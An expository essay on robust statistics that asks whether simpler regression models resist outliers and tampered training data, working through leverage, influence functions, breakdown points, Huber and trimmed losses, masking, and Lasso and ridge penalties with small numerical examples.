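# Outliers, tampered data and model predictions: does parsimony protect?

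## Outliers, tampered data and what parsimony means

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a case from things known about it. In machine learning, as in much of the statistics that preceded it, people collect cases for which they already know the answer, choose a general form for the rule, and use a fitting procedure to find the version of that form that agrees best with those cases. Because the rule depends on the data, a few wrong or bizarre data points can change it and the estimates it produces. It is far from obvious that simple rules suffer less from this than elaborate ones, though people often say they do.

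Suppose an assessor has a list of past house sales with the floor area and price of each house. This list is the training data. Floor area is the predictor (called a "feature" in machine learning) and price is the response. The assessor models price as a straight line in floor area, and the fitting procedure sets the line's two adjustable numbers, or parameters, which are its height and slope. The slope is also a coefficient, a number that multiplies a predictor. The resulting line is the fitted model, and the price it gives for a house outside the list is a prediction. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, write this generally as ŷ = f(x₁, …, xₚ), where f takes the values of p predictors for a new case and returns an estimated response ŷ. They note that "prediction" in this sense need not concern the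 future.

Real lists have more columns. *Ames Housing Data Set*, by De Cock, describes a collection for teaching regression, with 2,930 observations from Ames, Iowa, and 80 explanatory variables. But five houses are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose they measure 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 square feet, and each sold for exactly $200 per square foot. The usual fitting procedure, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, and here the slope is $200 per square foot. If a clerk then drops a zero from the largest sale, so that $600,000 becomes $60,000, the slope becomes minus $16. The new line values the smallest house at $308,000 and the largest, three times the size, at $276,000.

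Few models are simpler than a straight line in one predictor, yet one missing character drastically changed this one's slope. If the assessor minimises the sum of the absolute errors instead of their squares, the slope returns to $200, although this method can fail when the stray point also has an extreme floor area. A model's simplicity is separate from how its fitting procedure treats extreme points, and it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

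### Where extreme points come from

An outlier is a data point far from the pattern of the rest. No formula fixes how far it must be. The term applies whatever the cause, but the cause should determine how analysts treat the point.

Some outliers are recording errors, such as a dropped zero or a figure in square metres in a column of square feet. Course notes from the University of Illinois, *Measurement Errors*, distinguish these from values that are correct but highly unusual. Many of these correct values come from an anomalous event, a real event that produces genuine but extreme data, such as the COVID-19 shock. In a housing market, it might be a credit crisis or the closure of the town's only large employer. Other outliers come from tampering, as when a developer reports a few inflated sales to raise the valuation of its unsold houses.

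The assessor should discount the clerk's errors and the developer's fraudulently inflated sales because neither affects what the next buyer will pay. The crisis sales are harder to judge because they show how buyers behave under conditions that may return. A model fitted without them has no basis for estimating prices in the next slump, but a model that gives them full weight may undervalue every house in an ordinary year. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely another slump is, and the assessor cannot determine that from the list of sales.

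Contamination is the share of the training data that does not come from the process the modeller wants to learn about. Contaminating points can be accurate. The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance's *Sales usability criteria* exclude every sale at or below $10 from the state's sales studies, as unrepresentative of true market conditions. If a parent signs a house over to a child for ten dollars, the transfer is genuine and the price may be recorded correctly, but it still contaminates a model of market prices because the market did not set it.

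In practice, assessors have to guess what caused an outlier. The Cook County Assessor's Office, which values property in and around Chicago, flags suspect sales and leaves them out of the training data for its valuation models. One of its checks measures how far a sale lies from the average for its area and property type, in standard deviations of the logarithm of price. Because this check measures only how extreme a price is, it can flag a real bargain as well as a typing error or a fraud. Other checks use signs of a possible cause, such as matching last names or a foreclosure. Cruder rules are also common. According to an NYC Data Science Academy blog post, the documentation for the Ames data recommends omitting every house above 4,000 square feet, because several very large ones sold for very little. Following this recommendation lets a model fit ordinary houses more closely but discards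 evidence about very large ones.

Too much cleaning can also make predictions worse. Schenk and Kern argue that when prediction is the goal, the errors in the training data should resemble those in the data the model will later meet. An assessor who will always work from sloppy floor plans may therefore get better predictions by training the model on similarly sloppy plans than on corrected ones.

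Tampering also doesn't always produce outliers. Packt's *Cleaning Data for Effective Data Science* contrasts it with everyday errors, because people who falsify data want their changes to be hard to detect. For example, a developer who adds 8% to the prices of forty sales may escape a check that would catch one who triples a single price.

### Corrupted training data, altered inputs

A model can go wrong because of the data it was trained on or because of the input it receives later. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks in the training stage from attacks in the deployment stage, when the model is used on new data. In poisoning, a training-stage attack, someone deliberately inserts or alters training data to change what the model learns. Evasion happens during deployment. The attacker leaves the model alone and alters the input until the prediction changes, often so slightly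 that the input still resembles the original.

The developer with the inflated sales is poisoning the assessor's model, which changes the valuation of every house in the district. A homeowner who understates the floor area on a form to lower one tax bill is practising evasion, which doesn't change the neighbours' valuations. Extreme inputs also occur without an attacker, and the model's answer can then be badly wrong even if its training data is accurate. For example, the five-house line gives a price of $2.4 million for a 12,000-square-foot mansion by extending a pattern that nobody has observed beyond 3,000 square feet.

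NIST describes poisoning attacks that degrade a model for all its users, attacks that alter its predictions for a few chosen cases, and backdoors. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a poisoned valuation model might price houses sensibly unless the listing contains some odd phrase, so an assessor who checked it on ordinary listings would find nothing wrong.

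The word "robust" means little unless it is clear what a model is robust to. Schenk and Kern find that different communities use the word in senses that overlap only slightly. Some machine-learning researchers call a model robust if it withstands poisoning or evasion attacks, others if it keeps working when conditions change between training and deployment. Statisticians usually mean that outliers and small departures from a method's assumptions do not distort its results. Evidence that a simple model is robust in the statisticians' sense therefore does not show that it will withstand an attack.

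This is because an accidental error can hit any point, while an attacker chooses which point to change. In the example of the clerk and the five houses, dropping a zero from a random sale gives a slope of $272, $254, $200, $110 or minus $16, depending on which house it hits, from smallest to largest. On the middle house, the error lowers the whole line by $72,000 but leaves the slope at $200. An attacker who can remove one zero from one sale would choose the largest house. One point in five is contaminated in every case, but the points differ in leverage, which is how strongly a point's own response pulls the prediction at that point. A house's leverage depends on how unusual its floor area is.

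Random errors can also partly cancel, since a clerk who sometimes drops a zero will sometimes add one, whereas an attacker's points all push the estimate in the same direction. Average damage is therefore a reasonable measure for accidents, but for attacks the measure has to be the worst case. A method can do well on average and still fail in the worst case. Statisticians' breakdown point is a worst-case measure, defined as the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far.

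How much an attacker can do also depends on access. Schenk and Kern point out that when a national statistical office gathers its own data, very few of the people or firms in it could meaningfully alter the training data, except perhaps very large companies. The risk is greater when the office relies on outside data providers.

### What parsimony means

Parsimony means simplicity of a model, in at least four senses. A model may have few predictors, such as floor area alone rather than all 80 columns of the Ames data. It may have small coefficients, so that it keeps all 80 columns but none can change the predicted price much. It may have few parameters, which are adjustable numbers of any kind. Or it may have low flexibility, meaning that it can fit only a limited range of patterns, whatever the data. A straight line can represent prices that rise or fall with floor area, but not prices that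 rise up to 2,000 square feet and then level off.

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (*PNAS*, January 2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues sort these notions under two competing definitions. Parsimony by components is a preference for models with fewer meaningful parts, such as causes, mechanisms or variables, so using few predictors falls under this definition. Parsimony by constraints is a preference for less flexible models, meaning those that could capture fewer distinct patterns in data. Common ways to reduce flexibility are cutting the number of parameters and holding coefficients close to zero.

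In everyday regression, a model with more components can usually fit a wider range of patterns. Adding the age of the house to the assessor's line, for example, adds a component and widens the range of price patterns the model can represent. But a model with few components can also be very flexible. Dubova and colleagues cite a nonlinear model with a single parameter that can trace anything from a straight trend to the outline of an elephant. A wave whose only adjustable number is its frequency gives some idea of how this is possible, because if it oscillates fast enough, it will pass close to almost any scatter of points within its height. Such a model is about as simple as a model can be if we count parameters, but hardly simple at all if we consider constraints, since it can fit almost anything. Their opposite example is quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged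 matter, which has many theoretical components but makes such precise predictions that it has almost no room to accommodate a different result.

Dubova and colleagues also keep ease of understanding out of their definitions and treat it as something that parsimony may or may not bring. A 2012 study they cite, by Soyer and Hogarth, gives this separation some support, since academic economists in the study drew faulty inferences from a linear regression with only one variable. Dubova and colleagues also suggest that it may be more useful to call the whole modelling process, including the fitting procedure, simple or complex than to apply those labels to the model alone. The small example of the five houses supports this, since the same two-parameter line had a slope of minus $16 under one fitting procedure and $200 under the other.

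### The case for parsimony as a defence

Dubova and colleagues do not favor simplicity for its own sake. In the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham’s razor* (2025), Dubova says the usual justifications for parsimony "haven't stood the test of time". According to the same article, though, finance, engineering and computer science sometimes overlook simpler models that would be more robust and more accurate. The intuitive case that simplicity protects against bad data has three premises. Each can be tested against evidence, and the meaning of "simple" varies slightly among them.

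The first premise is that a simple model, meaning one with low flexibility, cannot bend towards a stray point. A straight line can only tilt, as it did for the missing zero, whereas a very flexible curve can detour to one odd sale and return to the pattern on the other side. In the conventional view behind this premise, as Dubova and colleagues describe it, a model with many parameters follows its data so closely that it captures noise along with the stable pattern (overfitting), and slight changes in the data then lead to wildly different predictions.

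The second premise is that fewer predictors give a tamperer fewer ways to influence the model. If the assessor's model uses only floor area, falsifying the record of a kitchen's condition has no effect. If it uses all 80 columns, a false value in any of them could affect the result, whether someone poisons the sales records or fills in a form dishonestly later. This premise requires the model to have few components. Low flexibility alone isn't enough, because a model can use 80 predictors and still be inflexible.

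The third premise is that people can inspect a simple model more easily and so notice when something has gone wrong. Schenk and Kern give the example of a sparse linear regression, which uses few predictors because most of its coefficients are exactly zero. The remaining coefficients show directly how each predictor relates to the prediction. An assessor who reads that an extra square foot lowers the value of a house by $16 will look for the missing zero. In a model with thousands of interacting parameters, there may be no single number that looks absurd. The elephant-drawing model would not help either, because its one parameter is almost impossible to interpret. The premise therefore requires a model with few parts, each of which means something to the person reading them.

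## Theory: how far one data point can move a fitted model

A stray point can only tilt a fitted straight line towards itself, but this restriction does not limit how far the line tilts. Since the 1960s, the field of robust statistics has produced exact measures of how far a data point moves a fitted model, and they apply to both simple and elaborate models. A dataset of five points is enough to try them by hand.

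The points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5) lie exactly on the line y = x, where x is the predictor and y is the response. We change the last response from 5 to 25 and compare three models: the least-squares line, the mean of the responses, and their median (the middle response). The line has two parameters, while the mean and median each have one and give a prediction that doesn't depend on x.

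The least-squares slope is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of the predictor values, here 3. The five values differ from it by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. On the clean data the numerator is −2 − 2 + 0 + 4 + 10 = 10, which gives a slope of 1. After the change it is −2 − 2 + 0 + 4 + 50 = 50, and the slope is 5. The mean of the responses rises from 15/5 = 3 to 35/5 = 7. A least-squares line always passes through the point of means, now (3, 7), so its equation is y = 5x − 8. The responses are now 1, 2, 3, 4 and 25, and their median is still 3.

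| Model | Prediction at x = 1, clean | Prediction at x = 1, corrupted | Prediction at x = 5, clean | Prediction at x = 5, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 1 | −3 | 5 | 17 |
| Mean | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the corrupted point, the mean moved by 4 and the line by 12, so the simpler model moved less. At x = 1, where the true value is 1, both moved by 4 in opposite directions, and the mean ended up further from the truth because it was already 2 too high. The sum of squared distances from the true values 1 to 5 gives a fairer comparison. It rises from 0 to 240 for the line and from 10 to 90 for the mean, so the mean does better on the corrupted data but worse on the clean data.

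The mean moves less than the line, but a single data point can still move it by any amount. If the last response becomes 2,005 instead of 25, the line predicts 1,205 at x = 5, the mean predicts 403, and the median still predicts 3. The mean and the median are equally simple, so their difference must come from the fitting criterion. The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, while the median minimises the sum of absolute errors.

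### Leverage

The shifts of 12 and 4 follow from a single number for each model. Least-squares predictions are weighted sums of the responses, and the matrix H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ contains the weights. X has a row for each data point and a column for each parameter. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is the weight of a point's own response in the prediction at that point, which is its leverage. For a line with one predictor, it works out as

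hᵢᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

At x = 5 the leverage is 1/5 + 4/10 = 0.6. The mean has no predictor, so only the first term remains and every point has leverage 0.2. Raising the last response by 20 therefore raises the prediction at x = 5 by 0.6 × 20 = 12 for the line and by 0.2 × 20 = 4 for the mean. The entry of H that links the last response to the prediction at x = 1 is 1/5 − 4/10 = −0.2, which is why the line fell by 4 there.

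Unusual points are harder to see when a model has several predictors. The SAS documentation page *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* gives the formula hᵢᵢ = MDᵢ²/(n − 1) + 1/n for leverage. MD, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a point's predictor values lie from their centre, in standard deviations and allowing for correlations. A house with an ordinary floor area and an ordinary number of bedrooms can still have high leverage if the combination is rare.

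Leverages in a least-squares fit always sum to the number of parameters. For the line they are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which sum to 2, and for the mean they are all 0.2, which sum to 1. Average leverage is therefore the number of parameters divided by the number of data points. Dropping a predictor never raises the leverage of any point, and this is one of the few protective effects of using fewer predictors that can be stated exactly. But lower leverage only scales the damage down, and a single response that is extreme enough can still move the fit by any amount if its leverage is above zero.

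A point can have high leverage without being wrong. Leverage depends only on the predictors, so the point at x = 5 already had a leverage of 0.6 before the corruption. SAS, following Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990), separates good leverage points, which lie close to the pattern of the rest and make the coefficients more precise, from bad ones, which do not. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gives the example of an astronomical series with a single observation from antiquity. It might be the most valuable observation in the series or physically impossible, and its position alone isn't enough to tell which.

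### The contamination model

To study bad data in general, statisticians need a description of how it arises. Peter Huber, one of the founders of the field, proposed one in 1964, which Hampel writes as

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH.

Here F is the distribution the data come from, Φ is the normal distribution the analyst assumes, and H (not the matrix above) can be any distribution. Each observation comes from Φ with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε. In the long run, ε is the contaminated share of the data.

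Hampel collected estimates of the share of gross errors in data from several fields. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8 to 12%. In seismogram readings from different stations, one analyst identified 5% as certainly wrong and suspected another 2%. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10% of values are usually wrong. These figures are half a century old, and automatic recording has presumably since removed some kinds of error and introduced others.

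Even mild contamination can matter. The statistician John Tukey studied a case in which H has the same centre as the good data but three times the spread. Hampel reports that when a tenth of the data came from H, the efficiency of the mean fell to about 70%. Efficiency compares the variance of an estimate with that of the best available one, so an analyst using the mean would need about 1.4 times as much data to match the best estimate's precision. A mean that leaves out the top and bottom 6% of values stayed above about 95% efficiency at every level of contamination from zero to a tenth.

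Hampel also reanalysed ten measurements from a 1905 comparison of two sleeping drugs, which textbooks had reprinted for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the measured differences lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. Their mean is 1.58, while various robust estimates fall between 1.24 and 1.40. The usual 95% confidence interval around the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46. Dropping the highest and lowest fifth of the values before averaging gives an interval from 0.87 to 1.79, about half as long. The standard calculation doesn't show that a single measurement is responsible for much of the uncertainty.

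### The influence function

Leverage belongs to least squares. Hampel's influence function (he called it the influence curve) works for almost any estimate. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) he describes it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. It gives the rate at which the estimate changes when a small amount of weight goes onto one data point z:

IF(z) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε, as ε goes to 0.

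T is the rule that turns a distribution into an estimate, and δ_z is a distribution with all its weight at z. For the mean, the contaminated estimate is (1 − ε) times the old mean plus ε times z, so the influence is z minus the old mean. For the five clean points, the influence is 22 for a response of 25 and 2 for a response of 5. Replacing one of the five points moves a fifth of the weight from 5 to 25, so the mean should change by (22 − 2)/5 = 4, as it did.

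The mean's influence function is a straight line, so a point's influence grows without limit as it moves farther from the mean. For the median of a smooth distribution, all points above the median have the same influence, and all points below it have an influence of equal size and opposite sign. In a sample whose middle value is 3, for example, replacing a 5 with a 25 leaves the median unchanged. A robust estimate in Hampel's sense has a bounded influence function.

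For the slope of a least-squares line, the influence of a point (x, y) is

(x − x̄)(y − ŷ) / s²,

where ŷ is the clean line's prediction at x and s² is the average squared distance of the predictor values from x̄, here 10/5 = 2. The corrupted point has an influence of 2 × 20 / 2 = 20. It makes up a fifth of the data, so the slope rises by 4, from 1 to 5. The two factors in the numerator multiply, one for the point's position and one for its error. Hampel warned that limiting the error while ignoring the position would not be enough.

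### The breakdown point

A derivative describes small doses. To describe large ones, Hampel introduced the breakdown point, and Davies and Gather (2005) credit its simplified version for finite samples to David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, states that version as follows. Take n data points, replace any m of them with arbitrary values, and let β(m) be the largest distance that the estimate can move as a result. Then

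ε* = the smallest m/n for which β(m) is infinite.

This definition gives the adversary more freedom than the contamination model does, because the adversary chooses which good points to replace and what to replace them with.

For the mean and for the least-squares line, one point is enough, so ε* is 1/5 in the example, 1/n in general and effectively zero in a large dataset. For the median of five points it is 3/5, because the median stays within the range of the original five when two responses are replaced but can be anywhere when three are. Some statisticians, such as Loh in the lecture slides *Robust statistics* (2023), instead count the points an estimate can tolerate, which makes the mean's breakdown point exactly zero.

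In large samples, the highest achievable breakdown point is about 50%, because once the bad points outnumber the good ones, nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. This limit assumes that the estimate shifts with the data, so that adding 10 to every response adds 10 to the estimate. A rule that predicts 3 whatever the data has no parameters, and bad data can never move it. It is as parsimonious as a model can be, but its stability is worthless. Rousseeuw treats a good breakdown point as necessary but not sufficient for a method. One bad point can never break the median in the example, yet the median predicts 3 at x = 5, where the truth is 5. The assessor needs a line that resists bad points as well as the median does.

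### What different losses do with a large error

A loss function assigns a penalty to each residual, the difference between the actual response and the model's prediction, and the fitting procedure minimises the total. The derivative of the loss, usually written ψ, measures how hard each point pulls on the fit. Under squared loss, a point with a residual ten times as large pulls ten times as hard.

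Huber's loss for a residual r is r²/2 when |r| is at most a threshold k, and k|r| − k²/2 when |r| is larger. A small residual therefore affects the fit as it does in least squares, while the effect of a large one stays fixed at k. In practice k is about 1.5 times an estimate of the ordinary spread of the residuals. With k = 1.5 in the units of the response, the line fitted to the five points is y = 1.75x − 1.5, which predicts 7.25 at x = 5, where least squares predicts 17.

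We can check this by using the fact that the capped residuals must sum to zero, and so must their products with the predictor values. The residuals here are 0.75, 0, −0.75, −1.5 and 17.75, and the cap reduces the last to 1.5. The capped residuals then sum to zero, and their products with the predictor values sum to 0.75 − 2.25 − 6 + 7.5 = 0. If the last response becomes 2,005, its capped residual is still 1.5, so the line does not move.

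Now suppose the response is correct, but someone types the predictor as 50 instead of 5, so the last point becomes (50, 5). Its leverage is 0.998. The least-squares line flattens to a slope of about 0.055, and none of its residuals exceeds 1.5. No residual is large enough to reach the cap, so Huber's loss gives exactly the same line.

The balance conditions explain why. A residual above the cap at x = 50 would contribute 50 × 1.5 = 75 to the second condition, but the other four points together can offset at most 1.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 15. The line must therefore pass within 15/50 = 0.3 of the point at x = 50, whatever the response there. If that response were 5,000, the prediction would be at least 4,999.7. Minimising absolute errors fails in a similar way and gives a slope of 0.0625 for the point (50, 5). Rousseeuw therefore gives both methods a breakdown point of zero in regression when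 predictor values can also be wrong.

Without a predictor, the same loss tolerates far more corruption. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, shows that estimates of a single central value with this kind of capped pull have a breakdown point of 1/2. In the example, Huber's loss with the same threshold puts the centre of the corrupted responses at 3, as the median does. Adding one predictor lowers the breakdown point from 1/2 to zero, because a point can then have an extreme predictor value. Simplicity protects a great deal in this case, but only with a robust loss, since the mean is just as simple and a single point can break it.

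Later methods also gave less weight to points with unusual predictor values. According to Rousseeuw, the versions in use at the time had a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients including the intercept. This limit falls with each added predictor, from 1/3 for a straight line to 1/11 for a model with ten coefficients.

Another family, the redescending losses, reduces a point's pull once its residual is large enough. In one version that Hampel describes, the pull rises until the residual reaches 2.5 units, stays constant up to 4.5, then falls to zero at 9.5. The unit is the median distance of the values from their median. A gross outlier therefore has no effect, while a doubtful one has a partial effect.

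These losses have a weakness in regression because their total can have several local minima. In the example with (50, 5), with the unit set to 1, the stray point has a residual of −45 from the true line y = x and doesn't pull on it, so the fitting procedure can stop there. On the flat least-squares line, every residual is under 1.5 and all five points pull as they do in least squares, so a procedure that starts there stays there.

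Rousseeuw's solution was to judge a line from the start by the points it fits best. Least median of squares minimises the median of the squared residuals. With one predictor, this means finding the narrowest strip that covers half of the points. Least trimmed squares, a trimmed loss, minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, where h is a little over half of n.

For five points and a straight line, h is 3. The line y = x passes exactly through four of the points, so its three smallest squared residuals are all zero, and no other line passes through three points. Both methods therefore return y = x, whether the last point is at (5, 25), at (50, 5) or anywhere else. Rousseeuw proves that least median of squares has a breakdown point of ([n/2] − p + 2)/n, where [n/2] is n/2 rounded down. This is 2/5 here and approaches 50% in large samples for any fixed number of coefficients. In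 small samples the number of coefficients still matters, because each additional coefficient reduces by one the number of bad points needed to break the fit.

### The cost on clean data

These resistant estimators are less precise than the mean when the data contain no outliers. Cook, in an online comparison of the mean and the median, notes that the median's standard error is about 25% larger on normally distributed data. But the median becomes the more efficient of the two if as few as 1% of observations come from a distribution with more than about eight times the spread. Compromises between the two lose less precision on clean data. According to *Robust estimators*, an online textbook section, dropping the top and bottom 10% of values before averaging raises the variance by about 6%. Hampel puts the efficiency of both a Huber estimate with a threshold of 1.5 and the redescending estimate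 described above at about 95%.

The methods that survive the most bad data lose much more precision. The error of an ordinary estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data, while the error of least median of squares shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times. Least trimmed squares has the ordinary rate but low efficiency. Rousseeuw equates its efficiency on normal data with that of a known estimate of the centre, whose formula gives about 7% when the method keeps half of the points. Keeping three quarters raises this to about 28%, but then bad values in a quarter of the data are enough to break the fit.

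An analyst can recover most of the lost efficiency with a second step. Rousseeuw first fits the line by least median of squares, uses it to estimate the ordinary spread of the residuals, and then takes one step of a redescending fit from there. This brings the efficiency above 95%. A simpler alternative is to drop the points whose residuals from the robust line are very large and run ordinary least squares on the rest. The first fit only has to show which points to leave out, so its imprecision matters less.

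### Masking

Fitting by least squares, deleting the points with the largest residuals and fitting again can fail even with a single bad point. In the five-point example, the residuals from y = 5x − 8 are 4, 0, −4, −8 and 8. The uncorrupted point at x = 4 is as far from the line as the corrupted one, because the corrupted point has pulled the line towards itself. Deleting the uncorrupted point makes the fit worse, raising the slope from 5 to 6.1. Dividing each residual by √(1 − leverage), a standard correction, gives the corrupted point the largest absolute value, 12.6 against 9.6 for the point at x = 4.

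With two bad points, that correction can also fail. Changing the fourth response from 4 to 24 and leaving the fifth at 25 gives the least-squares line y = 7x − 10, with residuals 4, −2, −8, 6 and 0. One corrupted point lies exactly on the line, and the uncorrupted middle point has the largest residual, corrected or not. Statisticians call the first effect masking, in which outliers distort the fit so much that they no longer look unusual, and the second swamping, in which good points look like outliers.

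Least trimmed squares still fits y = x here and leaves residuals of 20 at both bad points. But two bad points in five is already its breakdown point. If the bad points had been in line with one of the good points, two different lines would each have fitted three points perfectly and tied on the criterion.

Rousseeuw demonstrated masking on a larger scale with 30 simulated points scattered around the line y = x + 2 and a cluster of 20 bad points far to the right. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and its largest residuals all belonged to good points. Huber's method and two of the methods that give less weight to unusual predictor values produced practically the same line as least squares. Least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09.

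He then tried a less obvious case, a regression on 20 wood samples with five anatomical predictors and an intercept. He had replaced four observations with outliers that were hard to spot in the table. Only one least-squares residual looked suspicious, and it belonged to a good observation. The residuals from the robust fit revealed all four outliers. He advised running both fits and trusting least squares if they agree closely. If they don't, the robust residuals show which observations are responsible.

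Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) conclude that finding a robust fit and finding the outliers that matter are essentially the same problem, since solving either one leads to the other. Rousseeuw and van Zomeren applied this idea in a chart that plots each point's robust residual against its robust distance from the centre of the predictors. The chart separates ordinary points, points with odd responses, good leverage points and bad leverage points.

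None of this explains why a point is unusual. Hampel wrote that robust estimates help to control and expose contamination, not to interpret it, and that they do not apply when estimating average income. The few enormous incomes are genuine and belong in the average, so a method that limits their effect estimates something else. His advice for such data was to fit a suitable model if possible, take great care with the extreme values and otherwise "hope and pray".

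## Theory: do fewer predictors or a penalty limit the damage?

An analyst can simplify a linear model by dropping predictors, or by keeping them all and adding a penalty, a term in the fitting criterion that increases with the size or number of coefficients. Dropping predictors lowers leverage, and the analyst can use simple algebra to calculate how much this helps when one response is wrong.

### What dropping a predictor guarantees

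Suppose response i changes by D. The fitted values, which are the predictions at the training points, then change by D times the ith column of the weight matrix H. H replaces any set of responses with the closest set of values the model can produce. Applying it a second time changes nothing, so HH = H. Because H is also symmetric, the ith diagonal entry of HH is the sum of the squared entries in the ith column:

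hᵢᵢ = Σⱼ hⱼᵢ².

The squared changes in the fitted values therefore add up to D²hᵢᵢ. The overall change is the square root of this sum, |D|√hᵢᵢ. In the five-point example, where D was 20, the sum is 400 × 0.6 = 240 for the line and 400 × 0.2 = 80 for the mean.

The leverages add up to the number of coefficients p because the diagonal of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ has the same sum as the diagonal of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, which is an identity matrix with p rows. To see what one more predictor does, regress it on the predictors already in the model and call its residuals e. The new leverage of point i is

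old hᵢᵢ + eᵢ² / Σⱼ eⱼ².

The second term is never negative, which is why dropping a predictor never raises a leverage.

Using fewer predictors helps limit the damage from accidental errors. With 100 houses, the average leverage is 0.05 in a model with 5 coefficients and 0.5 in a model with 50. A clerk's error in a randomly chosen sale typically moves the fitted values about √10, or 3.2, times as far in the larger model.

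The guarantee covers the overall change and the change at the corrupted point, but not every prediction. In the five-point example, the line's prediction at x = 2 doesn't change, while the mean's prediction rises by 4.

It also assumes that the analyst chose the predictors in advance. If the analyst keeps whichever predictors fit best, a false response can influence the choice, so H changes with the responses. A wrong predictor value changes H directly. For example, typing 50 instead of 5 raised a leverage from 0.6 to 0.998. The damage also still grows in proportion to D, so a tamperer who controls a point's response can cancel the benefit of halving its leverage by making the falsification 1.41 times as large.

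### Two penalties and one bad response

Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients to the least-squares criterion. The Lasso adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so gives a sparse model.

For the five points, the least-squares slope b is N/10, where N is the numerator Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ. If the penalty applies only to the slope, adding the ridge penalty 10b² changes b to N/20. Adding the Lasso penalty 10|b| instead changes b to (N − 5)/10 if N is above 5, or to zero if N lies between −5 and 5.

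| Last response | Least-squares slope | Ridge slope | Lasso slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2,005 | 401 | 200.5 | 400.5 |

The two penalties have the same effect on the clean data, but ridge halves the slope while the Lasso subtracts 0.5 from it. Ridge therefore also halves the change from the bad response. The Lasso leaves the full change of 4, because it subtracts the same 0.5 before and after the corruption. Under either penalty, a large enough error can still move the slope by any amount.

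### The Lasso as insurance against small errors

There is nevertheless a precise sense in which the Lasso is robust. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, consider an analyst who knows that the predictor columns contain errors and wants the coefficients that do best in the worst case. The errors in column j form a vector δⱼ whose length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most a known budget cⱼ. If Δ is the matrix of all these errors and ‖·‖ denotes length, the problem is to choose the coefficients β that minimise

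max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖.

Xu and colleagues prove that this worst case equals

‖y − Xβ‖ + Σⱼ cⱼ|βⱼ|.

The proof is short. Errors in column j affect the residuals only after multiplication by βⱼ, so they can lengthen the residual vector by at most cⱼ|βⱼ|. They achieve this maximum when every column's errors point along the existing residuals, with signs that make the residuals larger. Minimising the worst case is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary error plus a Lasso penalty. (The usual Lasso squares the first term, which gives the same solutions for a suitably changed penalty.)

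In this reading, the size of the penalty reflects how much error the analyst expects in each column. If the floor areas of the 2,930 Ames houses are each off by 10 square feet, the length of the error vector is 10 × √2,930, or about 541. A penalty set for that length would also cover an error of 541 square feet in a single house if the rest are correct. It would not cover the error of 1,800 square feet that results when a clerk drops a zero from 2,000.

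A larger budget doesn't solve this. In the five-point example, the predictor's deviations from its mean have a length of √10, or about 3.2. If the budget is at least that large, the permitted errors could erase all the variation in the predictor, and the slope with the best worst-case fit is zero whatever the responses are. Typing 50 instead of 5 is an error more than ten times that size, so a budget large enough to cover it would remove the predictor from the model. Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain that the Lasso gives sparse models because a predictor gets a zero coefficient if some permitted error would make it irrelevant.

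The theorem therefore does not cover a few arbitrarily bad rows, because their errors can exceed any budget fixed in advance. It also offers no special protection against false responses. If the responses may contain errors of limited length, the worst case increases by the same constant for every β, so the best coefficients stay the same. Ridge has a similar interpretation, with one budget for the whole table of predictors instead of one for each column.

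### One bad row breaks the Lasso

Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) prove in *Sparse Least Trimmed Squares Regression for Analyzing High-Dimensional Large Data Sets* that when the bad rows can be arbitrary, the Lasso has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as plain least squares. The LAD-Lasso, which replaces squared errors with absolute errors, has the same breakdown point.

A penalty depends on the size of a coefficient, and the slope of a line through the origin that fits a point exactly is the point's ratio of response to predictor. A tamperer can keep this ratio constant while moving the point as far out as necessary. For example, such a line might be fitted with a Lasso penalty of 10|b| to the good points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) and a bad point at (1,000, 100,000). A slope of 100 fits the bad point exactly, and the squared errors at the good points total 294,030 and the penalty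 is 1,000. Any slope of 99 or less leaves an error of at least 1,000 at the bad point, which adds at least 1,000,000 when squared. The fitted slope must therefore exceed 99. With absolute errors, the total is 990 + 1,000 = 1,990 for a slope of 100 and at least 2,000 for any slope of 98 or less, so the fitted slope must exceed 98.

Trimming removes the problem. Alfons and colleagues propose sparse least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals plus hλΣ|βⱼ|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With h = 4 and λ = 2, the method leaves out the bad point and gives a slope of about 0.87. Its breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n, however many predictors there are.

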